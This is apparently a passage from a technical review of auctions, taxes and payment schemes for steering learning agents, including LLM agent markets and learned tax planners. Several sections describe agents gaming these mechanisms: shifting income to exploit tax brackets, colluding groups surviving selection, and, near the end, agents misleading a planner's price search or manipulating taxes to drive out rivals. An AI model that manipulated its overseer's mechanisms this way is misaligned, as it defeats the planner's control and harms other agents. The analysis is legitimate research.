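In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the Hayek machine with language models. The agents in a population share one frozen model and differ only in their prompts, bids and wealth. Each agent uses one prompt to decide whether it should act on the task in its current state, and another contains its instructions for acting if it wins. At each step, the highest bidder among the agents that decided they should act wins the turn. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, or to the house if it is the first. The last agent to act collects the reward for the result.

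Every agent periodically pays rent, and the system removes any agent that runs out of money. If this happens during a task, the system also restores the other agents' wealth and replays the task. It then adds new agents, either by varying the prompt of a rich agent or by correcting the prompt of a failed one. The first time a new agent is eligible to act, it bids slightly more than the highest rival bid, which guarantees it at least one trial, and it keeps that bid permanently.

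Fixed bids can still come to reflect value, because agents with bad bids go bankrupt. Suppose acting in a recurring situation is worth 0.80 to the best available agent, the current winner bids 0.60, and each newcomer bids 0.05 more than the current winner. An equally good newcomer enters at 0.65, takes over the work and earns 0.15 each time. The old winner still pays rent but earns nothing, so it eventually goes bankrupt. Later newcomers enter at 0.70 and 0.75, but one that enters at 0.85 loses money whenever it wins. Qi and colleagues prove that the highest surviving bid ends up at most one newcomer's increment below the true value.

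The proof assumes that the situation keeps recurring, that payoffs stay the same, and that good new agents keep arriving. But an agent's payoff depends on the bids of the agents that act after it, and those bids change with the population. The experiments were also short, with 30 training tasks in finance and 100 in mathematics. Each agent has a single bid for all situations, so it can't bid more when the work so far looks promising. During testing, the system switches off all payments and uses only a ranking of prompts, in which the highest-ranked agent that chooses to act does so.

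### Means, best runs and ablations

Qi and colleagues tested the system in five domains, mostly with agents that could not do the whole task alone. The planners, executors and verifiers in mathematics could write only short outputs. In finance, each agent could use one of four research tools. The comparison systems included single agents with access to everything.

| Task | Mean | Best | Comparison |
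|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition problems (accuracy) | 43.9% | 57.0% | 51.9%, single agent |
| Finance questions (accuracy) | 52.5% | 65.0% | 45.0%, single agent; 50.0%, agents that debate |
| Scientific research (accuracy) | 8.5% | 20.0% | 1.8% mean and 5.0% best, self-improving agents |
| Cloud data transfer (cost) | 673 | 657 | 930, evolutionary coding agent |

The headline result for MATH compares the best run, which scored 57.0%, with the officially reported 51.9% for the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, working alone. The mean across runs was 43.9%, so a typical run did worse than the single agent. Training helped, since the population started at 15.9%, but the results do not show that the market usually beats one unrestricted agent on this benchmark.

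The best run may also have been lucky. When Qi and colleagues changed the rent or the size of the rewards, the mean score fell by 2 to 5 points, but the best run's score fell by 10 to 13. The finance test had 20 questions, so each was worth five points, and the mean advantage over debating agents equaled half a question.

The evidence is stronger for cloud data transfer, where the mean cost over three attempts was also well below the comparison. A group of agents that sampled repeatedly without evolving got the cost down only to 999. On a chip-design task, the system reduced the average energy-delay product, which combines energy use and running time, to 39.3, compared with 43.1 for a single agent using the same model and 80.2 for a specialised search method.

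In ablations, the researchers removed one part of the system at a time. The results suggest that rewriting prompts mattered much more than auctioning the right to act. In finance, the mean fell from 52.5% to 26.0% without the correction of failed agents, and to 33.5% without the copying of successful ones. Without auctions it fell only to 48.0%, a difference of less than one question.

The prompts changed in sensible ways. In the scientific domain, the executor's instructions grew from four general points to eight specific checks, such as comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns and substituting the answer into the equations. Early in training, one successful solution took ten steps and used a verifier repeatedly. A later one took three because the executor did much of the checking itself, although verifiers were still available. In the cloud task, agents learned to make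 cheap checks before paying for an expensive evaluation.

Specialists also survived competition from an agent with all four finance tools. The generalist's descendants multiplied briefly, then died out, leaving a single generalist. Its prompt had accumulated cautions about every part of the job, while the specialists' prompts had become more exact about their own tools.

### Selection without incentives

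Gemp and colleagues object that the agents in Economy of Minds are not economic actors. The economy selects them by their wealth, but they do not adjust their participation to earn more. If the planner taxed an action, no existing agent would do less of it to save money, but the agents that did it most would be more likely to go bankrupt.

This objection limits what we can conclude from the experiments about aligning self-interested agents. They show that wealth can serve as a score for deciding which prompts to copy, correct or discard, even when only the final result earns a reward. They don't test whether payments keep an agent honest if it can plan, lower its bid or make a deal with a rival. Qi and colleagues did try letting the language model choose the bids, but fixed bids worked better.

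The payment rules still matter, because selection can favor agents that exploit a loophole even if none of them understands it, as happened when the Hayek machine's agents came to survive on outside money. Qi and colleagues' analysis allows for something similar, because payments within a group of colluding agents cancel out. The group can survive as long as it does not lose money to outsiders, whatever its individual members earn.

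### Agents that learn what to bid

Gemp and colleagues also keep the language models frozen, but give each agent a small neural network that learns to bid. The network estimates what the task in its current state is worth to the agent, which is the expected resale price minus the cost of running the model. If an agent expects to resell the task for 0.90 and spends 0.10 running the model, the task is worth 0.80 to it. The network then chooses what fraction of that value to offer. At 70%, the agent would bid 0.56 and expect to keep 0.24.

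The training is necessary because unassisted models misjudge their chances of success and token costs, as Fradkin and Krishnan found in *MarketBench* (2026). The small networks base their decisions only on the profit from the current transaction, so they have no incentive to attempt the longer schemes that could defeat Chang and colleagues' auction.

The experiments use the three payment rules that Chang and colleagues had compared. Under the second-price rule, the platform tops up the buyer's payment so that the seller receives the full winning bid. Under the credit-conserving rule, the seller receives only the second-highest bid. Under the first-price rule, the buyer pays the seller its full bid. Agents learn to bid below their value only under the first-price rule. For the other two, Gemp and colleagues fixed each bid at the agent's estimated value.

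### A step with only one buyer

Gemp and colleagues simulated a chain of translators with only one agent for each operation, unlike Chang and colleagues, who used exact clones. A finished translation earned $1. Translating directly from French to English cost $0.50, while going through Spanish cost $0.02, but only one agent could continue the task from Spanish.

With no rival, that agent paid nothing under the second-price rule, and the platform had to give the seller $0.88. Under the credit-conserving rule, the seller received nothing. Under the first-price rule, the lone buyer learned to bid almost nothing. Neither of these last two rules included a subsidy, so the agents that translated into Spanish could not recover their costs and went bankrupt. Their exit left some earlier steps with a single buyer too, and the failure spread back through the steps until the whole market collapsed.

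This danger can exist even when a step has more than one agent. Two agents could translate a German text, but for any given task only one of them moved it towards the target language. The other had no reason to bid, so the useful agent faced no competition.

Adding a second agent for each operation, with a slightly different cost, was enough to restore the cheap route. With two agents per operation, only two of the four bidding methods worked reliably under the first-price rule, but with four agents per operation, all four did. The rival can be much worse than the winner. For example, suppose a two-step task pays 1 and the first step costs 0.3. The first agent breaks even if the runner-up for the second step would pay 0.3 for the first agent's work. The runner-up would pay that much even if finishing the task cost it 0.7.

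Gemp and colleagues chose the first-price rule for the remaining experiments because it needs no subsidy and, in their view, passes more value back than the credit-conserving rule. The first reason is strong, but the second is less certain. A winner that knows the runner-up's bid offers barely more, so the first-price rule passes on more only when the winner is unsure of that bid and bids higher to be safe. Trivedi and colleagues also point out a practical advantage of the first-price rule, which is that a winner that pays its own bid need not trust the platform to report the second-highest bid honestly.

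### News Market and Omni-MATH

The News Market experiment simulates a research service that pays for access to publishers' archives. Gemp and colleagues generated 1,000 fictional controversies about companies, so that models could not answer from memory. They spread the documents across four archives, and agents had to follow clues from one archive to another to answer a question. Two agents competed to search each archive, one with narrow queries and the other with broad ones, and a sales agent wrote the answer.

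| System | Success rate | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, small model (Gemini-3.5-flash-lite) | 48.4% | 0.035 cents |
| Market, same small model | 73.4% | 0.102 cents |
| Single agent, larger model (Gemini-3.1-pro-preview) | 78.8% | 1.060 cents |

The market came within about five points of the larger model at a tenth of the cost. Nearly half of the market's cost comes from a central assessor, a language model that reads the task before each auction and scores every agent's likely usefulness from 0 to 10.

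The result also depended heavily on how the agents learned to bid. The 73.4% success rate came from a method that lowers the bid fraction after a win and raises it after a loss. With PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, success was only 40.0%, worse than the single agent. PPO compared each profit with the agent's past average. If an agent used to earn 0.20 per sale and now earns 0.10 because it must bid more, the win counts as worse than average and the algorithm lowers the next bid. If the agent raises its bid and still loses, its profit of zero also counts as worse than average. Agents trained with PPO therefore bid too little when competition increased.

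The savings did not extend to HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. The market answered 85.0% of questions correctly, compared with 84.8% for a single agent using the same model, but it cost about eight times as much. The assessor accounted for around 94% of the market's cost.

One experiment used Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level math problems, to test whether an auction can decide when agents should stop working on a problem. One group of agents proposes solutions, another checks them and a third revises them. A submitter bids against the checkers and revisers for the right to hand in the current answer, so work continues only when one of them values the next step more than the submitter values stopping.

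The market solved 74.83% of the problems, with an average of 0.28 revisions per problem. A language model prompted to decide whether to revise solved 72.59%, with an average of 0.24. Always revising once solved 70.54%, and always revising twice solved 71.80%. The market's 2.24-point gain over the prompted model is statistically significant, but it may not come from the auction, because the market used a value estimator that Gemp and colleagues had trained on similar problems, while the prompted model had only its instructions. Training the prompted model on the same data would have tested the auction's effect more directly.

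### What underbidding costs

Even with competition, a first-price auction can choose the wrong agent. If one agent values a prompt at 10 and bids 7, while another values it at 8 and bids 7.5, the second agent wins and welfare is 8 instead of 10. The loss arises because the agents lower their bids by different amounts, not because the bids are low.

Trivedi and colleagues calculate how much welfare can be lost when agents bid for a single prompt. Their measure, the price of anarchy, is the share of the best possible welfare that the worst equilibrium preserves. For any distribution of values, that share is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, provided no agent bids more than its value. If the agents' values are independent, it is at least 86.5%, and the guarantee is nearly as strong if the values are nearly independent once everyone has seen the prompt.

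Close rivals also improve the bound. Suppose at least two agents always value the prompt at half the average top value or more. Competition between them keeps the winning bid at or above that level, so the winner must value the prompt at least that much. The general result then guarantees 63% of the other half, for a total of 50% + 31.6%, or about 82%.

Real competition is less reliable. If models each reach 90% of the average top value, but only on nine prompts out of ten, the guarantee is 63% with two such models, about 74% with four, and about 84% with sixteen.

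In a simulated market of 110 models, the losses were much smaller than these bounds allow. The equilibrium preserved 99.2% of the best possible welfare, or 98.8% when Trivedi and colleagues searched for a bad one. A router that chose the best model for each type of prompt preserved 89.4%. But the simulated bidders had their own expected success on each prompt, while the router had only the prompt's type. With the bidders' estimates, the router could have picked the best model every time. An auction therefore has an informational advantage only if the agents have information about themselves that the router lacks.

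Smaller markets were more fragile. In a market with one strong general model and three weak or specialised ones, a bad equilibrium lost 5.1% of welfare. Replacing one of the weaker models with a second general model reduced the loss to 0.8%.

The platform can create competition by entering its own model, announcing its value and bidding that amount. Trivedi and colleagues analyse single prompts, but this could also help a chain with only one buyer. In the two-step task, a platform model that could do the second step at a cost of 0.5 would bid 0.5. The other agent would have to match that bid, and the first agent would keep 0.2 after its own cost of 0.3.

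The welfare bounds do not automatically apply to chains, where each low bid also reduces what earlier agents earn. If every buyer pays 90% of what the task is worth to it and no agent has costs, the first seller in a chain of ten sales receives only 35% of the final reward. The News Market chains averaged about three steps, so the results are weak evidence of whether long chains would survive.

### Procurement and subcontracting

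In a procurement auction, a buyer announces a job and agents state what they would charge. *Markets, not planners* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach. According to Gemp and colleagues, its agents act as contractors that can subcontract parts of a job, and they estimate only their own costs. One central model estimates the value of the work. Trivedi and colleagues describe the payment rule as a form of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism.

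The central estimate of each agent's chance of success matters because the cheapest agent may not be the best. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (2026) gives each provider a cost and a probability of success. Suppose a job is worth 10 if it succeeds. Agent A succeeds 90% of the time at a cost of 4, so hiring it yields an expected surplus of 5. Agent B succeeds half the time at a cost of 1, for an expected surplus of 4. VCG would choose A and pay it 5, the highest cost it could have reported and still won. But if the central model puts A's chance of success at 75%, VCG chooses B, and A can't correct the mistake by reporting its cost honestly.

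Subcontracting can cause a further loss even when every auction is truthful. Suppose A's cost of 4 includes a subtask that one subcontractor can do for 2 and the only other bidder can do for 3.5. In a second-price procurement auction, A must pay 3.5 for that subtask. A's total cost rises to 5.5, its expected contribution falls to 3.5, and it loses the job to B. This happens because A must count the subcontractor's profit as a cost, although that profit is only a transfer.

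A poster by Li, Li and colleagues, largely the same team, describes a market in which a separate language model for each job weighs price against reputation. An agent can publish a successful solution as a "patent" and charge others to use it. The fee pays the agent for a benefit to others that it would otherwise ignore, much as Pigou's bounties do.

### How decentralised these markets are

No orchestrator assigns the steps in Economy of Minds or in Gemp and colleagues' market, but both still rely on central parts.

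| Function | Economy of Minds | Gemp and colleagues' News Market |
|---|---|---|
| Setting bids | A fixed rule when an agent enters | Each agent's trained network |
| Judging who is useful next | Each agent's own prompt | A central assessor |
| Underlying model | One model shared by all agents | One model shared by all agents |
| Final reward | An evaluator outside the market | An evaluator outside the market |

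The assessor in the News Market fills much of an orchestrator's role. Its prompt already sets the order of the workflow, because it requires the assessor to give the sales agent a score of 0 or 1 until the necessary facts are present, and a high score afterwards. The bidding networks receive only the assessor's scores and a marker of ownership, not the task itself, and they learn how much to offer at each score. Gemp and colleagues did not compare the market with a system that chose the agent with the highest score, so the experiment can't separate the contribution of the prices from that of the assessor.

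Economy of Minds leaves this judgement to the agents, although the researchers wrote the initial roles and restricted who could act near the end of a task. *Agora* (2026) is more centralised than either, because the system computes each agent's bid from its calibrated confidence, price and speed. The agents don't choose their bids, so payments can't influence how they bid.

When agents share one model, the market can bring together less private knowledge. Agents in both systems have different prompts, and the News Market agents also have access to different archives. But they have the same weaknesses, so an error that one agent misses may well get past the agent that checks its work. Models from separate companies would have more varied knowledge and costs, and their owners would have stronger reasons to hide both.

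The evaluator is the hardest part to remove, because every price in the chain derives from the reward it pays. In these experiments, the evaluator could usually compare the result with a known answer or measure it directly. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that a commercial platform could use software tests, user ratings or another model's judgement. If the evaluator accepts persuasive but wrong answers, competition will raise the price of work that leads to them. The planner therefore still has to measure what it wants, even when auctions divide the reward among the agents.

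In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues consider how such markets should connect to the human economy. They classify agent economies by whether they were designed or emerged unplanned, and by how freely money and effects pass between them and the rest of the economy. They expect a vast agent economy to emerge unplanned, with few barriers between it and the human economy, and warn of systemic financial risk and greater inequality. Their proposals include auctions to allocate resources fairly and "mission economies", which would direct agents towards collective goals.

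By this classification, both Economy of Minds and the market of Gemp and colleagues are designed and almost completely closed. Their agents' profits exist only inside an experiment, and a bankruptcy harms nobody. If the agents used real money and had separate owners, they would have reason to collude or bid maliciously. Gemp and colleagues leave these problems for future work.

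## Taxes and subsidies set while the agents are still learning

A planner that taxes actions has to find the right rates itself, whereas in a chain of auctions the agents' bids set the prices. If the planner does not know in advance how much harm an action does, it can only try a tax, watch how the agents respond and adjust the rate.

This gives the planner a two-level problem. In the inner loop, the agents learn what to do under the current payments. In the outer loop, the planner changes the payments to improve the result, often while the agents are still adapting to the last change.

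Welfare excludes transfers, so a new tax has no immediate effect on it. If the planner taxes the shared server and both agents keep sending loads of 4, welfare stays at 32 whatever the tax rate. A tax can change welfare only by changing what the agents do next, so the planner has to estimate how the tax will affect their learning.

### Looking one learning step ahead

Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, derived a rule for setting payments while agents are still learning. Their planner assumes that each agent will take a small step in the direction that raises its own payoff, payments included. For each agent, the planner multiplies the rate at which a change in the payment would shift that step by the rate at which the shift would change total welfare. The sum of these products over all agents is the gradient of welfare after the next learning step, and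 the planner moves the payments in that direction.

Suppose each agent on the server changes its load by a tenth of its marginal payoff at each step. If both loads start at 4, a tax of 1 per unit would lower each by 0.1 in the next step. At loads of 4, welfare rises by 4 per unit of load removed from either agent. The tax would therefore add about 0.4 to welfare through each agent, or 0.8 in total, so the planner raises the tax. The estimated gain shrinks as the loads fall and reaches zero when the total load is 6.

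Baumann and colleagues tested the rule on pairs of simple learners in three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each learner earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 4 and a lone cooperator nothing. In Chicken, a learner also does better by defecting against a cooperator, but mutual defection is the worst result for both. In Stag Hunt, cooperating is the best reply only if the other learner cooperates. Each learner started with a 25% chance of cooperating. The planner could add or subtract up to 3 from each learner's reward, and its objective included a small penalty for doing so.

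| Game | Both cooperate, no planner | Both cooperate, with planner | After switching the planner off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag Hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

The first two columns give the probabilities after 4,000 rounds, and the last gives them after another 4,000 without the planner. Cooperation lasted in Stag Hunt because it is an equilibrium of that game even without payments. In the other two games, the planner had to remain for cooperation to continue.

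Keeping the learners cooperating cost little, however. At first, cooperation was rare and the planner rewarded it. Once the learners usually cooperated, fining the few defections cost less, and the payments shrank towards zero. Baumann and colleagues note that a planner can always align the learners by paying each of them the other's reward, which is a Groves transfer with no baseline. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that would cost 3 per learner in every round of cooperation, and the cost would not shrink over time.

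These results depend on the planner having access to the learners' internal parameters and being able to calculate the value of every outcome exactly. When it had to estimate the values from samples of play, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell to 61.3%, and the average payment per round rose from 0.77 to 3.31. Baumann and colleagues suggest inferring the parameters from the learners' actions, but left this for later work. The planner was also less effective when it had to balance its budget by only moving rewards between the two learners. Cooperation in Stag Hunt then averaged 69.2% and varied greatly from run to run, because redistribution cannot make mutual defection worse for both.

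### Learned Pigouvian taxes

A planner can also learn taxes without access to the agents' internal workings. In *LOPT* (Hua, Gao and colleagues, 2023), the planner is a neural network that learns by trial and error which taxes lead to a high total reward. At every step, it observes the state of the world and every agent's action, takes a percentage of each agent's reward, and hands out the proceeds as allowances. A penalty for any gap between taxes and allowances pushes it towards a balanced budget, and a "bank" lets it save revenue for later.

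One test was a game called Escape Room. In the two-agent version, one agent must pull a lever, losing 1 point, so that the other can open a door and earn 10. Ordinary selfish learners failed completely because each waited at the door. The planner learned to tax the agent that opened the door and pay the one at the lever. With this tax, the agents reached the best possible total of 9 and left in a single step.

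In the harder test, Cleanup, agents earn 1 for each apple they pick. Apples stop growing if waste builds up, but cleaning earns nothing. In an example with five agents, one became a full-time cleaner and received large allowances, two divided their time, and two only picked apples and paid heavy taxes. With two agents, the method came close to the best possible total on both a small map and a larger one with scarcer apples. But several ordinary learners also came close on the small map without a tax, so the small-map results are little evidence of whether the tax was needed.

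The theory behind the method is weaker than the experiments. Hua and colleagues measure an agent's externality as the drop in total reward when that agent alone departs from the best joint plan. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone defection lowers the total from 6 to 4, and a charge of 2 deters it because the defector gains only 1. But the total includes the agent's own reward, so an action that gains the agent 5 and reduces the others' reward by 6 lowers the total by only 1. A charge of 1 would not deter that action, whereas a Pigouvian tax would charge the full 6.

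Hua and colleagues also prove that a planner that maximises total reward will learn a tax "qualitatively equivalent" to the optimal one. The proof ignores the agents' influence on one another, which causes most of the difficulty. In practice, the planner trains on total reward and never calculates the flawed measure, so the method can work even where the proof does not apply.

### The AI Economist

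In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) had earlier trained a planner to set income taxes in a simulated economy. Four or ten agents gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses to earn money. Each run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps. The planner sets a tax rate for each income bracket at the start of each year. Every agent receives an equal share of the revenue.

Zheng and colleagues trained this planner to improve welfare, not to price a harm. They measured welfare in two ways, as equality multiplied by productivity and as an average of the agents' utilities weighted toward those with low incomes. They compared the planner's taxes with those from a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates the best rates from the distribution of incomes and from how strongly people cut their earnings when taxes rise.

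In a one-step economy of 100 agents, where the formula's assumptions hold, the learned taxes closely matched those set by the formula. In the full simulation with four agents, the learned taxes did 8% better on the weighted average and 12% better on equality times productivity. With ten agents, the gains were 2% and 8.6%.

The formula did worse because it treats each agent's response as independent, but these agents traded with each other. Only the most skilled builder earned enough to pay the rate in the second-highest bracket. When the planner raised that rate, this builder bought less wood and stone, prices fell, and the two least skilled agents lost income too. The usual method estimated the agents' sensitivity to taxes at 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3. Zheng and colleagues used the best-performing value in their comparison, which favored the formula.

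High-earning agents also learned to exploit the tax rule by moving income from one year to another so that more of it fell into brackets with low rates. This lowered their taxes because the learned schedule's rates were highest on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and much lower just above that. For example, if the first 100 coins earned in a year are taxed at 50% and the rest at 10%, an agent that earns 100 in each of two years pays 100 in total, while one that earns 200 in one year and nothing in the other pays 60. If the two rates are swapped, the agent with steady earnings pays 20 and the other pays 60. This explains why Zheng and colleagues did not see agents shift income under a version of the US federal schedule, whose rates rise with income.

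The learned taxes still gave the highest welfare, since the planner had trained against agents that were free to do this. But the planner could adapt only to tricks the simulation allowed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the result depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on agents having no responses outside the modelled actions. The ranking might have been different if agents could hide income or leave the economy.

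### Giving the agents time to adapt

A planner that judges a tax too early can choose the wrong one. Suppose it introduces a tax of 6 on the untaxed server, and each agent again changes its load by a tenth of its marginal payoff in each round. The loads fall from 4 to 3.4 and then to 2.98. A planner that measures welfare at that point finds almost 36, the maximum, and concludes that 6 is the ideal rate. But the loads keep falling towards 2, and welfare falls back towards 32, the same as with no tax.

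If the planner reacts to such readings, the agents face another new tax before they have adjusted to the last one, and neither side has a stable problem to learn from. To address this, Zheng and colleagues trained the agents before the planner began to optimise. At first, the penalty for working was small, so that inexperienced agents would not learn to do nothing. They then gradually raised the penalty and later introduced taxes. The first taxes were highly random, so the agents had learned to respond to many different schedules by the time the planner started looking for a good one.

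*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the two loops with language models. Its 100 workers had personas and skills based on US census data, and each chose how many hours to work. Another language model acted as the planner and adjusted the rates in seven tax brackets, by at most 20 percentage points at a time. The models were supposed to learn from the results of earlier choices, which were included in their prompts, and neither loop changed the model's weights.

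The planner did much better with longer tax years. It reached 62.3% of the best achievable welfare with years of 8 steps, 64.9% with 16, 84.9% with 64, and 90.0% with 128 or 256. This pattern fits the roughly 120 steps that workers needed to settle after a tax change. The runs with short years also had fewer steps overall, but every run had between 23 and 47 years, and one of the two best results came from the run with the fewest years. The planner therefore probably did worse with short years because it evaluated taxes before the workers had settled, rather than because it had too few attempts.

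The planner's instructions also affected the result. Removing the sentence that encouraged the planner to explore new rates lowered the result from 84.9% to 77.9%. Removing the sentence that told it to settle on the best rates found so far lowered the result from 84.9% to 63.0%, because a planner that keeps experimenting keeps disrupting the workers' behavior.

It is less clear how the planner compares with the Saez formula, because Karten and colleagues say in one place that the planner produced higher welfare and in another that the two were similar. The comparison also put the formula at a disadvantage. They applied it only once, at the start, using an estimate of the workers' sensitivity to taxes, which would change as soon as the rates did. All the workers were copies of one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, playing different roles, so the experiment tests the two loops more than it tests how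 people or independent agents would respond to a tax.

### Promises that the planner rarely has to keep

None of these experiments shows how much a planner must spend to change what learning agents do. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) answers that question for agents that play the same game repeatedly. The planner announces what it will pay for each combination of actions, the agents act, and the planner pays. It can reward agents but not fine them. It wants them to play a particular equilibrium of the original game, and it wants its average payment per round to shrink towards zero. The paper assumes only that the agents are no-regret learners.

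Suppose two agents can each use an old protocol or a new one. They earn 0.5 each if both use the old one, 1 each if both use the new one, and nothing if they differ. Learners can get stuck on the old protocol, because an agent that switches alone drops from 0.5 to zero. The planner therefore promises 0.6 to any agent that uses the new protocol while the other uses the old one.

| The other agent uses | Old protocol earns | New protocol earns | New protocol earns with the promise |
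|---|---|---|---|
| Old protocol | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 |
| New protocol | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The new protocol is now better for each agent whatever the other does, so both learn to use it, and the planner then pays nothing.

The planner's payments while the agents are learning depend on how quickly they learn. Suppose each agent's regret, its total shortfall against its best fixed action, is at most 100 over 10,000 rounds. An agent loses at least 0.1 each time it uses the old protocol, so it can do so at most 1,000 times. The other agent can collect 0.6 each time, so it receives at most 0.06 per round on average. Raising the promised payment to 1 lowers that maximum if the regret limit stays the same. Each mistake then loses the agent at least 0.5, so it can make at most 200, and the average payment is at most 0.02 per round.

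In other games, an agent may be indifferent between the target action and another one, even when everyone else plays the target. The planner then has to pay a small bonus every round for playing the target. A smaller bonus costs less per round but lets agents make more mistakes for the same regret, and mistakes trigger the larger promised payments. If regret grows like the square root of the number of rounds T, the best choice of bonus makes both the average payment and the share of wrong play shrink like T^(−1/4), so cutting them by a factor of ten takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

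A fixed total budget is not enough, however long the game lasts. Suppose the planner in the protocol example can spend only 50. Agent 1 could use the new protocol and collect 0.6 per round while agent 2 stayed with the old one. After 83 rounds the planner could no longer afford the promised payment, and both agents could use the old protocol from then on. Without the promise, both using the old protocol is an equilibrium, so neither agent adds regret by doing so, and any regret from the first 83 rounds becomes negligible when averaged over a long game. The agents would still qualify as no-regret learners, but the planner would have failed. Zhang and colleagues prove that the total budget must grow with T, although it can grow more slowly than T.

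The planner also has to know the payoffs of the game and an upper limit on the agents' regret, and it must see what every agent does. If the game has several moves, the planner ideally sees each agent's whole strategy, including what the agent would have done in situations that never came up. If it sees only the moves the agents make, no fixed limit on the promised payment works for every game, because the situation in which a promise would help may be rare. A promise that applies in one round out of 100 has to be about 100 times larger to have the same effect.

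Steering is still possible if the largest promise can grow with T, but the rate guaranteed in the worst case falls to T^(−1/8), so a tenfold improvement takes 100 million times as many rounds. In most of the games that Zhang and colleagues simulated, however, a promise of at most eight times the largest possible payoff brought a standard learning algorithm to the exact equilibrium.

Vanishing rewards can help agents choose a better equilibrium, but they cannot keep agents at an outcome that is not an equilibrium. In the server example, each agent wants to send more when both loads are 3, so the planner must keep taxing or paying them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a planner that can only give rewards would have to pay each cooperator at least 1 in every round. The planner in Baumann and colleagues' experiments could maintain cooperation while spending almost nothing because it could threaten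 fines.

### Finding the price of an action

A planner that doesn't know the agents' payoffs can learn how much it must offer them to act differently. Coase's farmer and cattle-raiser face a similar problem if neither knows how much a larger herd would earn or how much of the crop it would destroy. Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Mitigate Externalities*, ask whether Coase's result still holds when both parties have to learn their preferences as they go.

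In one model, an upstream and a downstream player each face a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. The upstream player's choice also affects the downstream player's reward. Without property rights, the pair may never reach the best total reward. Property rights and transfers restore a version of Coase's result. The downstream player has to learn what its own options are worth while also learning how much to offer an upstream player that is still learning too. Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, reports that later work extends this to tree-shaped networks, where payments between neighbours are enough to bring everyone to the best joint action.

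Helou also extends the idea to a Markov decision process with one planner and one agent. The agent chooses every action, and the planner can only offer payments. The planner's mechanism has two phases.

In the first phase, the planner finds the smallest payment that would persuade the agent to take each action in each state. Suppose a fast action earns the agent 0.5 and the planner 0.1, while a clean one earns the agent 0.2 and the planner 0.7. The agent needs 0.3 to choose the clean action, but the planner doesn't know this. The planner offers 0.5 over many episodes, and the agent usually accepts. It then offers 0.25, which the agent usually refuses, and then 0.375, which the agent accepts. Each batch of episodes halves the range of possible payments, so the planner can find the smallest one to within 0.001 in ten batches.

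In the second phase, the planner can obtain any action by paying its price. It runs an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm as if it were choosing the actions itself, and subtracts each action's price from its own reward. The clean action is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 to the planner, and the fast one, which needs no payment, is worth 0.1. The difference of 0.3 equals the difference in total welfare, 0.9 against 0.6, because the price is exactly what the agent gives up, so paying it subtracts the agent's loss from the planner's reward.

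Helou proves that the welfare lost through learning grows more slowly than the number of episodes T, so the average loss per episode tends to zero. The rate depends on the length of the batches and on how fast the planner's algorithm learns and the agent's regret grows. If the agent's regret grows like T^(1/2), the planner might use batches of T^(3/4) episodes. If the planner's algorithm learns at least that well, the average loss shrinks roughly like T^(−1/4).

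The proof assumes that the agent visits every state often enough for the planner to test prices there, which is doubtful in a large environment, especially if some states are dangerous. The proof also needs an agent that responds to payments, and the stated regret condition does not guarantee this. Helou compares the agent with the policy that would be best for it without payments, so an agent that ignored every offer could meet the condition. The proof works only if the comparison includes the payments.

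In the accompanying simulation, a single agent could reach its goal by a fast and polluting route, a slower one, or a detour that reduced pollution. A fixed subsidy for the detour increased welfare and reduced pollution, which supports the general case for a Pigouvian bounty. However, the simulation does not test the two-phase mechanism, and its planner did not have to discover the price.

### Agents that anticipate the planner

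An agent that understands the price search can manipulate it. Suppose the agent in the example refuses every offer below 0.55 for the clean action. The planner concludes that the price is 0.55 and still prefers to pay it, since 0.7 − 0.55 = 0.15 is more than the 0.1 it gets from the fast action. The agent now earns 0.75 per round instead of 0.5. It gave up 0.2 each time it refused an offer of 0.5, but only during the search.

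The theorem rules this out by assumption, because refusing good offers throughout a long batch creates more regret than its condition allows. But an agent that accepts this regret ends up richer, so a low-regret agent is not necessarily a good model of a self-interested one. Helou cites a 2025 model by Wu, Zhong and Yang in which the agent may deliberately mislead the planner while it learns.

On the server, an agent can even manipulate the taxes to drive out its rival. Suppose the planner sets each agent's tax per unit for the next year equal to the delay that each unit of its load caused the other agent this year. If both agents respond only to the current tax, loads of 3 and taxes of 3 are a stable outcome, and each agent keeps 9. Suppose agent 1 then raises its load to 6 and holds it there. Each unit that agent 2 sends now delays six units of agent 1's work, so the planner raises agent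 2's tax to 6. At that tax and with that much delay, agent 2 gains nothing from the server and leaves. Agent 1 no longer delays anyone, so its tax falls to zero and it earns 36.

Welfare is still 36, but only because both agents' work is equally valuable. If a unit of agent 2's work were worth 14 instead of 12, welfare would be highest, at 49, with agent 2 alone on the server. Agent 1 could still drive agent 2 out by holding its own load at 7, and welfare would then be 35. A no-regret assumption does not rule out this strategy, because agent 1 loses money only until agent 2 leaves, so its average regret over a long game can still be close to zero.

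The learners in Baumann and colleagues' experiments could not do anything like this, because they followed the gradient of their current reward. But the planner's rule was inspired by LOLA, an algorithm in which an agent looks ahead to its opponent's next learning step and tries to influence that step to its own advantage. An agent could use the same method on a planner.

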